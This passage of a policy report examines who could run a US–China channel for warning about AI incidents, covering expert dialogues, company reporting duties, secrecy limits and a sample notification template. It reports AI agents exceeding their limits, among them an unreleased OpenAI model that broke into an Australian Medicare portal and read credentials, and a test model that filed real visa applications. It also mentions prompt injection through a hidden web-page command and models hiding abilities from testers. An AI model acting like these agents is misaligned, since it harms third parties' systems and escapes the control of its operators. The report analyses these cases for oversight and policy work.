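Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, counts twelve Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is among the longest-running. It had held twelve rounds by 2026 and brings together nearly 40 experts. It receives money from two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo. The American participants include Edelman and Ryan Hass, a former official who now directs Brookings' China centre. Xiao Qian, who proposed technical exchanges on evaluation, is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side.

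In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms in national security, which they updated in January 2026. It lists American and Chinese definitions side by side without merging them. CISAC and its Chinese partners had produced a similar glossary for nuclear security in 2008.

The dialogue also led to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals who might misuse AI. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions it as a sign of progress. Later in May, Scott Bessent said the purpose of the official talks was to address the same risks. The experts may have influenced him, but both governments had many other reasons to worry about these risks.

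MacCarthy and Schonander also say the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official 2024 meeting in Geneva. If it did, the delegations made poor use of it. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. The two Cold War academies handled their agenda better. At one of their meetings, they combined items that both sides had suggested, according to a National Academy of Sciences (1986) summary.

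The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical and include researchers from other countries. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five of them since October 2023. Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human permission and helping to develop weapons. A July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Andrew Yao attended, as did Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has also won the Turing Award.

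Other groups include people from business or government. Former officials, academics and industry experts meet in a dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in October 2025 and, unusually, publishes what its members agree on (the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025)). In August 2026, Chinese government agencies met American non-officials in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

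CISAC also has current dialogues with China. One of them, with Chinese military institutes that work on cyber issues, covers cyber security, military applications and crisis management. Of all these groups, CISAC comes closest to the subject of the new channel.

Observers disagree about whether contact is growing. Li thinks research cooperation intensified after Trump returned to office. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that chances for Chinese and American researchers to meet had become "increasingly limited" (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). She wants them to be able to meet without fearing trouble over later travel. Li and Xiao could both be right if a small circle of well-connected experts meets often while ordinary researchers do not.

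### How results reach governments

These groups deal with governments mostly through informal contacts. Before their first formal trip to Beijing, CISAC's members met State Department officials for a briefing, and Panofsky had already reported to the American ambassador on his earlier visit. Many participants in the AI dialogues once worked in government and know whom to call. In April 2026, three American specialists, two of them former security officials, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing how humans might lose control of AI. Their account, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), describes how they presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs of such a loss of control. They also talked privately with Chinese officials and people from industry.

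Getting ideas into policy is harder. Li finds no mechanism for bringing the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into the work of NIST, the US standards agency. He also thinks the experts who attend such dialogues and those who brief Congress belong to largely separate groups.

Chinese experts tend to work closer to the state, so their views, helpful or harmful, may reach senior officials more easily. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that senior officials received summaries of Chinese arms-control experts' views, some very pessimistic. The group thinks it highly likely that these views played a role in Beijing's decision to suspend official talks.

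### Kimmel's survey

Kimmel's 2026 survey is the only one that compares such experts with people who have negotiated for the government. He asked seven former US officials, who had taken part in official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work to rate the same twelve topics. Some of the topics came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*.

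Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks would make real progress) and on value in reducing serious risks. The former officials and the Track 2 group broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable, but the Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds. When Kimmel combined the two scores, the leading topics were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

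These numbers aren't reliable enough to rank the topics. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, which could easily change the order. Kimmel found both the officials and the Track 2 group through his own contacts and some referrals, so he may have reached people who think as he does. The officials were also all American, but a topic is feasible only if Beijing wants to discuss it too.

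The difference in optimism is more believable because it appeared on almost every topic, but its cause is unclear. The officials may have learned from experience how easily official talks fail. The Track 2 participants may know more about AI, or they may be more optimistic because people who expect little from such meetings stop attending. The survey gives a reason to ask former negotiators to check the experts' proposals. It doesn't help in choosing an operator, because Kimmel asked what the governments should discuss, not who should carry a warning.

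### Too far from the incident

An academy would usually hear of an AI incident late. The AI company's engineers would see it first, then perhaps the victim's security staff and a government agency, while academy members might learn of it from the news. Neither the academies nor the dialogue groups have staff on duty day and night. The American and Soviet academies met twice a year, which was often enough to debate missile defence but would be far too seldom to help stop an AI agent spreading through a hospital's computers.

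They also could not order anyone to act. A scientist who received a warning would have to find an official willing to believe it. The official might reasonably ask why the warning had come from a university, and hours could pass before anybody called the company. These groups are good for testing ideas because they are deniable, but that would be a weakness here, because the government receiving a warning would need to know that the other government stood behind it.

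Xiao seems to see the problem much the same way. She has as much reason as anyone to promote unofficial talks, but she proposes handling emergencies through designated contact points between the relevant government agencies.

The two academies also differ in their ties to government. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body, while the American academy is private, though it advises the government and takes government money for some of its work. American rules make some partnerships awkward, since the Commerce Department restricts exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Even in permitted conversations, participants may reveal more about their country's models than they intended, a risk that IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* examines.

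### Helping a channel that someone else runs

These groups could help the channel a good deal without running it. They have already begun defining terms. A Chinese duty officer who reads that an American model has "escaped" needs to know whether it has copied itself to other computers or merely reached a website that its developers had blocked. A participant in several exchanges, writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, was struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety" itself. The governments could attach an agreed list of terms to the channel's procedures, using the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary as a first draft.

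Scientists could also review incidents after an emergency. Governments would give both sides the same factual record, and the experts would work out what had happened, whether the warning had been clear and what it should have included. China-US Focus reports that past expert exchanges have reviewed case studies and run simulations, and describes this work as especially valuable. Such reviews would resemble the navies' yearly meeting, except that the experts could only recommend changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would likewise use Track 2 for less sensitive exchanges and leave the rest to governments.

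When officials stop talking, an unofficial group can maintain some contact. It could not take over urgent warnings, but it could keep correcting the definitions, and each side might learn from it whether the other wanted to resume. Unofficial talks can also introduce people who will later work together. Garwin said CISAC had convened the first meeting between Chinese and American experts from the nuclear laboratories. This indirectly helped to start the laboratories' own joint programme on technology for securing nuclear material. An AI dialogue could likewise introduce the staff who would answer each other's alerts.

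### The five tests for scientists

The AI scientists have less first-hand knowledge than CISAC's members did. Zhu's and Panofsky's groups included people who had designed nuclear weapons. Many leading figures in the AI dialogues work at universities and research institutes, and they may understand how a model could deceive its testers without ever having seen the records of a real incident. The dialogues would have more first-hand knowledge if more engineers from the AI companies joined.

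Members of these groups have a real but modest stake in the talks. Panofsky cared deeply about arms control, and Zhu's scientists also had a practical motive, because a test ban would affect their work and they wanted to know what was coming. If an AI dialogue ended, a university researcher who took part would lose contacts, access and perhaps a grant.

Individual American and Chinese scientists have close counterparts in the other country, but their institutions don't. CISAC needed three years, a mutual friend and the approval of China's military leadership to get a standing Chinese counterpart. An AI group could start sooner because the dialogues already exist, though its Chinese members would still need permission from higher authorities for anything sensitive.

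Scientists almost completely fail the authority test because they can't send a warning in a government's name or change what a company does. Their freedom to speak for themselves under a standing arrangement still has some value.

They do best on staying power, although their record is uneven. The arms-control talks outlasted the Cold War, but the Chinese series was interrupted for about three years after 1988. Funding can also end. According to the research centre CGSR, a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million over fifteen years on unofficial nuclear talks with China, then withdrew its support in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and Beijing had refused to begin an official dialogue. Private foundations fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which protects it from a similar government decision, but the donors may lose interest.

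## The companies that build the models

Engineers at the AI companies keep records of real incidents, while university scientists in the AI dialogues may never have seen such records. The companies' logs show what instructions a model received, which machines it contacted and what it did on them. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the engineers can also cut off its internet access or shut it down.

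In this respect, company engineers resemble ships' captains more than government officials do. A captain in the 1960s saw the near miss himself, recorded it in the ship's log and could change course. A direct line between companies would put two such people in touch. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese cloud provider's network. Without needing a minister's approval, one of the company's engineers could tell the provider's security staff which addresses the agent had used, what it had copied and when the company had switched it off. The staff could check much of that against their own records.

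Companies already report some incidents without a legal order. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself told the government about them.

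The case is weaker for open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Many Chinese companies release models this way. The developer builds the model but doesn't operate other people's copies, so it has no logs from them and cannot turn them off.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on safety through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, such as a warning to other developers about a new way around safeguards. Incident reporting is a formal notice from a company to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. In incident response, the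 affected developer leads the work of containing the event and recovering from it.

A US–China channel would involve all of this work. An urgent warning would start as an incident report and then go to a second government. Its recipients would want help responding, probably from the engineers who had found the problem. A yearly review like the navies' would be a form of information sharing.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have experience only with sharing information. In March 2025 they agreed to exchange information about flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. All the members are American. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

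### What the law requires

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to give users a way to report problems, and to tell the government about illegal content. The second duty concerns a model's output more than an agent's actions.

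Chinese companies also have duties under ordinary computer-security rules. They must tell the industry ministry about flaws in their network products within two days, and since November 2025 they have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Because those rules mostly cover a company's own products and systems, a developer whose agent broke into someone else's network might not be sure the rules applied. Staying silent would still be unwise, since the CAC could demand answers anyway.

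In late 2026 the United States still had no federal law requiring AI developers in general to report such incidents. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose them immediately. It then put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process, Hoefer reports. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

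Some states have gone further. California's 2025 law gives large developers 24 hours to report critical safety incidents that put lives in imminent danger and 15 days to report most others. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. The California law is aimed at catastrophes. For example, it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so an agent that merely copied files from a government website would probably not qualify.

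Members of Congress have proposed several federal duties for AI companies. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, including one with incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill might not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model.

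Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require the largest developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Until one passes, the American end of the channel will depend largely on companies reporting incidents voluntarily.

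### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

The Australian Medicare case shows how slow voluntary reporting can be. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands and read internal files. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was still looking for the original figure.

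Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) both date the break-in to 18 June 2026, when it was already early on 19 June in eastern Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages, which the government tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face break-in prompted a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in (83 by Australian dates), the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

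OpenAI held the logs all along, but nearly eight weeks passed before its staff recorded what the model had done. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, and OpenAI says its current systems would have alerted staff to the activity. The company then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have shortened this second delay, but would not have shortened the first.

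The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach in June, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

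The email also seems to have contained an error. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But in IT-Online's reproduction, OpenAI's later public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from the portal.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information." The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, had warned in May that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as if the company already knew the cause. The two positions are compatible if a company can send a brief first notice and correct it later. OpenAI now seems to report break-ins more quickly; it told the government of New South Wales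 about another one within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion. If Chinese officials had found an American company's agent in a government system in June, they might have spent the summer deciding how to retaliate before any email arrived.

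### The nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Companies from rival blocs have exchanged incident reports before. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, electricity companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They launched it in Moscow in May 1989, with regional centres in Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. Members sent one another reports of equipment failures and human mistakes, and visited one another's plants. The operator of a Soviet-designed reactor in Finland, for example, could learn from a fault at a similar reactor in Ukraine.

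Nuclear plant operators had a strong common interest in safety, because an accident at one plant could turn voters against all of them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its plants. So an operator in Japan or the United States had good reason to care how well Soviet operators ran their reactors.

Most importantly, the Soviet and American operators did not compete for the same customers. A Soviet plant could not sell electricity to a household in Ohio, so its managers lost no business to an American utility when they admitted a mistake. Companies that designed and sold reactors did compete internationally, but the association was for operators. It kept members' reports confidential, which encouraged candour but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how candid the Soviet operators were.

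Governments handled the urgent warnings. Under a convention adopted in 1986, they agreed to notify affected countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The operators could concentrate on learning from faults, including ones too small for foreign ministries to want to discuss. The nuclear precedent therefore supports including companies in technical exchanges more than letting them run an emergency line.

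AI companies share some of the operators' interest in preventing one another's accidents, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But American and Chinese developers compete for customers around the world, and one side could gain from the other's accident. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Asia Society thinks the order may have encouraged companies and governments abroad to look at Chinese models. An American company's report of a dangerous failure could also encourage them to look at Chinese models.

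The Frontier Model Forum's members share information even though they are rivals, but they do so under one country's laws and about a short list of subjects. Nuclear operators had less to hide from one another than AI companies do, because a report about a failed pump reveals little that a competitor or an attacker could use.

### Why a company might not call

The Frontier Model Forum says companies become less willing to share information if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive advantage. A call to China would raise all three fears.

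Competition law limits what rival companies may agree among themselves, so the Forum's members needed special legal and technical arrangements before they could exchange information. A notice that only reports a break-in should raise few difficulties. Discussing how to respond is riskier, because a joint decision to delay or withdraw a kind of product could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

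Export controls could make it illegal for an engineer to tell a Chinese company exactly how an agent got past its restrictions. American rules can treat technical information given to a foreigner as an export, and the government restricted Fable 5 because it feared that foreign adversaries could defeat the model's safeguards. The engineer's explanation might give away similar information. Company lawyers would probably want a licence, or at least official advice, before letting the engineer speak to the Chinese company.

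American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. An American engineer might not know whether a Chinese engineer asking about a model's behaviour wanted to contain an incident or improve a copy. Private contacts would also carry political risks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, members of both parties in Congress pushed for investigations and tighter chip controls. Other executives may decide that talking regularly to Chinese companies is not worth the risk.

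A company's first notice of an incident may also become evidence against it. In November it was still unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law, but the government was considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Australia has not yet specified whether officials could use information from a company's incident report for other purposes. A company that reported to Beijing would know even less about how the authorities might use its admission.

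A stock listing gives a company another reason to wait. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and news of a serious incident could lower their price. Investors might sue if they learned that a foreign government had heard about the incident before they did.

### Feeding a channel that someone else runs

Most of these obstacles shrink if each company reports to its own government and officials pass the warning on. Companies would then not need to negotiate with foreign rivals, and each government could decide which technical details to send abroad. Captains similarly reported to their own navies, rather than to the other side, under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

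Australia is moving towards the first half of such a system. On 10 November, Albanese said his government would require AI companies to report breaches and would create a regulator with the power to punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament they would welcome such a law, and acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Their support commits them to little so far, because the government has not published a draft with deadlines or thresholds.

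A reporting duty for the US–China channel would have to cover unreleased models, since the model that broke into the Medicare portal was unreleased. It would also need a much shorter deadline than the AI Kill Switch Act's 15 days. The government would have to staff an office at all hours to receive reports, so that an urgent warning did not sit in a public inbox.

Penalties are harder to design. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely combine learning and punishment well, because people report less when they expect a fine. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a company that feared punishment for everything it found might search less thoroughly. The government could instead punish companies for reporting late and limit how prompt reports can be used against them. A company that reported promptly might still face consequences for the incident itself.

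Officials also should not rely on developers alone. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration received reports of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added information about many collisions that others had also reported. Similarly, a hospital or cloud provider might find an AI agent in its network before the developer has checked its logs.

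Sending every warning through a government would slow it down, and officials might remove details the other side needed. They might also hold a warning back because it was embarrassing or because trade talks were going badly. A legal duty on companies would not prevent any of this. The governments could preserve more detail by having a company engineer join the call or answer written questions, but they would still need to agree in advance on when a warning had to go out.

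### How companies fare on the five tests

Companies have the best first-hand knowledge of models on their own servers. They can explain an agent's instructions and trace its actions in more detail than anyone else. The Medicare case shows that they do not always check their records of this activity, and they may have no such records for open-weight models.

AI companies have mixed incentives to use the channel. A company whose model was spreading through Chinese networks would want Beijing to know that the spread was accidental, since retaliation or new regulation could do the company great harm. After a smaller incident, staying silent may seem less damaging than reporting it, especially if nobody outside the company has noticed.

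American and Chinese companies employ engineers who do very similar work, so they could form well-matched pairs, but the companies are not equally free to talk. An American company can disclose an incident on its own initiative, within the limits of export law. A Chinese company would probably consult the CAC before admitting to a foreign rival that its agent had caused harm, so a channel between the two companies would not keep the Chinese government out.

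Companies can stop their own systems, an authority no other candidate has. But they cannot speak for a government, and an American company could not use its logs to rule out an operation that Washington had kept secret from it.

It is doubtful that a company-run channel would last. Company security teams can exchange messages without waiting for a summit, and they might keep talking when diplomats are not. But either government could stop them with a sanctions order or a phone call, and Chinese and American AI developers have no standing agreement they would be reluctant to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they have no business there to protect by keeping a channel open.

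## What an owner could say without giving secrets away

A warning about an AI incident has to describe a technology that each government wants to keep from the other. Frontier models are worth a great deal of money and are dual-use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military purposes. An account of how an AI agent got into a hospital's network also shows others how to get into one. Supporters of the channel think a short factual notice can leave out the sensitive parts, but sceptics doubt that such a notice would be of much use.

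### Who keeps which secrets

Military secrets constrain the armed forces most. If a naval drone went off course because something had interfered with its navigation, an officer who explained the fault would be telling the other side how to cause it again. The officer could more safely say that nobody had ordered the drone to go there.

Trade secrets constrain the companies most, since they would rather not describe an unreleased model or how it got past their safeguards. These secrets can also restrict what government officials say. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers show officials their models before release, under confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). A government tester working under such terms might understand an incident and still need the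 company's consent to describe the model to Beijing.

Political officials would have the most trouble protecting intelligence sources, because they read intelligence reports. Suppose American eavesdroppers learned that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model and had not yet told its own government. Warning China might prevent serious harm, but Chinese security officers would immediately start looking for how the Americans found out.

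Governments sometimes warn rivals without explaining how they know, which protects their sources but makes the warnings easy to disbelieve. In March 2024 the United States told Russia, without revealing its source, that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, possibly on a concert. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed the American warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall.

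University scientists hold the fewest secrets of any candidate, and for the same reason they have the least to report.

### What the navies left out

The Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided most of these difficulties by covering conduct that both crews could see. When a Soviet ship shone a searchlight onto an American bridge, the Americans could protest by giving the ship's name, its position and the time. The Soviet navy could check those facts with its own crew, and the Americans did not have to say what their own ship was doing there or what its radar could detect.

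This approach kept the navies' secrets but left some of their most dangerous encounters out of the rules. A submarine's position is its main secret, so the agreement required a signal when submarines were exercising nearby but set no rules for when two submerged submarines met. In February 1992 the USS *Baton Rouge* collided with a Russian submarine near Murmansk, and in March 1993 the USS *Grayling* hit a Russian ballistic-missile submarine in the Barents Sea. All four submarines were nuclear-powered.

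### Whether AI has visible conduct

An AI agent's conduct can be visible too. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the voluntary guidance that three American agencies published in October 2026 defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The examples include moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions. An official could report any of these without knowing how the company trained the model.

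Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The website's owner would often have a record of the visit, much as the Soviet crew had seen its own searchlight.

The American definition leaves a gap for a US–China channel because it treats an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an adversary. Suppose criminals hid a command in a web page, and an American company's AI agent read it and attacked a Chinese bank. The agencies would not count this as a control incident, but Beijing would want to hear about it just as urgently.

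Conduct and capability are also harder to separate in AI than at sea. A ship that cuts across a carrier's bow reveals nothing new about its engines, but an AI agent that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, and any notice about the break-in reveals that ability. Other incidents have no outward sign. For example, thieves can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without the other country seeing any change.

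### A sample notification

To get the channel running quickly, the IAPS memo *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommends a standard text template for serious incidents, describes who should receive the notices and gives examples of when to send one. Text suits this purpose better than a telephone call because security staff and lawyers can agree on the template's fields before an incident, and a tired official is less likely to reveal a secret by accident.

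Karson and Koh's earlier recommendations would limit notices to factual, technical information, excluding intelligence and any discussion of blame. Other channels would handle attacks that one government attributes to the other. An incident would also have to endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, so many of the break-ins that Triolo has in mind would not qualify.

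The sample below is an illustration, not IAPS's own form. In it, an AI agent that an American company was testing has broken into the computers of a freight company in Ningbo, a Chinese port.

| Field | Sample entry | What the entry could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Entered at 02:10 UTC on 3 March; last active at 09:45 | How long the company took to notice |
| Systems affected | Two booking servers, with their internet addresses | Little, unless the sender learned of the break-in by spying |
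| Intended? | No. The operator gave no instruction to enter them | Whether a government was involved |
| Contained? | The company stopped the agent at 09:50 and is looking for copies | How well the company controls its model |
| Model identity | Unreleased general-purpose model, reference 14 | That a new model exists, and something of what it can do |
| Method | The agent created one account and altered three files | How to repeat the break-in, if the entry gave every step |
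| Vulnerability used | A flaw in the booking software; its maker knows | A way into every other company that uses the software |

Giving the time of the incident and the affected systems would reveal little about the sender. A late notice would show that the sender had been slow to detect the incident, but the freight company could work that out from its own records. The sender should always leave out how it learned of the incident, even when saying so would be harmless, so that the omission never stands out.

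Intention may be the hardest field for a government to fill in, though it looks like the simplest. Both governments prefer to leave some of their cyber operations unacknowledged. If Washington denied involvement in ten incidents and declined to answer about an eleventh, Beijing would suspect that Washington was behind that one. The sample entry avoids this problem by reporting only what the operator knows. This is less reassuring than a White House denial, which political officials might still have to supply separately.

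The freight company most needs to know whether the agent has been contained, because that determines whether its staff should disconnect their machines. Saying that it hasn't been would embarrass the American company, but withholding that fact would let the agent go on spreading. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the developer might have to admit that it could not stop other copies.

A reference number lets later notices identify the same model without naming an unreleased product. The recipient doesn't need the name as long as it knows whether anyone outside the company can run the model.

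The method field should contain only the traces that the freight company's staff need to clean their computers. The staff do not need the prompts or the full sequence of steps, which might show a Chinese developer how to get similar performance from its own model.

The vulnerability is the most dangerous entry, because a port in California may use the same booking software as the freight company. Until the software's maker releases a fix, a precise description would give the recipient a way into American systems. The sender could tell the maker first and meanwhile advise the freight company to take the software offline. That advice would still reveal which program is faulty, and a skilled team may then find the flaw for itself.

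Regulators ask for much more than this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Regulators need to know the cause so they can prevent the next incident, but a rival government needs to know what to do in the next few hours and could exploit the cause more easily than any other detail.

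Negotiators could take the other fields from existing documents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has an AI incident reporting framework with 29 data elements, and NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes work to turn it into an international standard. China's guidelines rank incidents partly by the importance of the affected services and data and by the business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). If the two sides agreed on a severity scale, a notice could give the grade in one word.

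Some details also become less sensitive with time, such as a model's name once the company has released it, or a flaw once users have installed the fix. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes consultation and review after an incident as well as notification. The first notice could therefore be brief, and the two sides could discuss the method months later.

### What the law allows

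The June executive order restricts what American officials could tell China about a model's abilities. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and to decide which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It also asks developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials could not normally send Beijing a classified score, but the order's classified testing would not by itself prevent them from reporting an agent's visit to a server in Ningbo, since that is not a test result.

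The order is a bigger obstacle to Scott Bessent's hope that the two sides will compare their testing methods. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* lists Bessent, as Treasury secretary, among the officials responsible for the classified tests. He could let American testers discuss how to keep a test secure, or how to notice that a model is hiding its abilities, but he could hardly let them compare the hacking tests themselves.

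The Treasury also leads a new clearinghouse that checks reports of software flaws and coordinates fixes, according to Mondaq. The department that talks to China about AI will therefore know about many flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Its staff could quickly check whether it was safe to mention one in a notice. But Chinese officials might wonder what else the department's information was used for, since American agencies keep some flaws secret for spying.

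American export rules affect companies more than the government, which can authorise its own messages. The rules on hacking tools exempt some technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which gives a company some protection when it reports a break-in. The Commerce Department wrote this exemption in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and a company's lawyers might doubt that it covers an explanation of how a model escaped its restrictions.

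China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, is a broader constraint. It covers economic, scientific and technological matters as well as defence, and it also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. An official who sends state secrets abroad without permission risks prison. These categories are so wide that a duty officer could not safely decide alone which facts about an accident at a Chinese laboratory to send. If the leadership approved each field of the template in advance, the officer would have some protection, which might do more to get Chinese warnings sent than any promise of confidentiality from Washington.

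China's 2021 two-day rule for reporting software flaws applies directly to the last field. It also forbids anyone to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese company could therefore tell an American software maker about an unpublished flaw in its product, but could not tell the US government. American researchers have traced such reports from the ministry to bodies connected with China's main civilian intelligence service, so American officials would have to assume that any unfixed flaw they described to Beijing would soon reach Chinese hackers.

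### What rivals can share at low risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which kinds of safety work are least likely to help a rival. Their paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considers four dangers of joint work: it might advance risky abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden way into shared software.

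They then rated four areas of work against each danger. Writing shared protocols carried minimal risk on every count, because it mostly puts existing knowledge into an agreed form. Research on ways to verify claims about AI systems was slightly riskier, and shared infrastructure and joint evaluations carried up to moderate risk.

Evaluations are risky to discuss partly because testers have to draw out a model's best performance to learn how much harm it could do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, raised its scores on many tasks, and a rival could use such a technique to improve its own systems. This is a problem for the AI institutes, because part of the case for letting them run the channel is that they could compare tests when nothing has gone wrong. They could reduce the risk by starting with tests for false or biased answers, or with ways to make test results more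 reliable.

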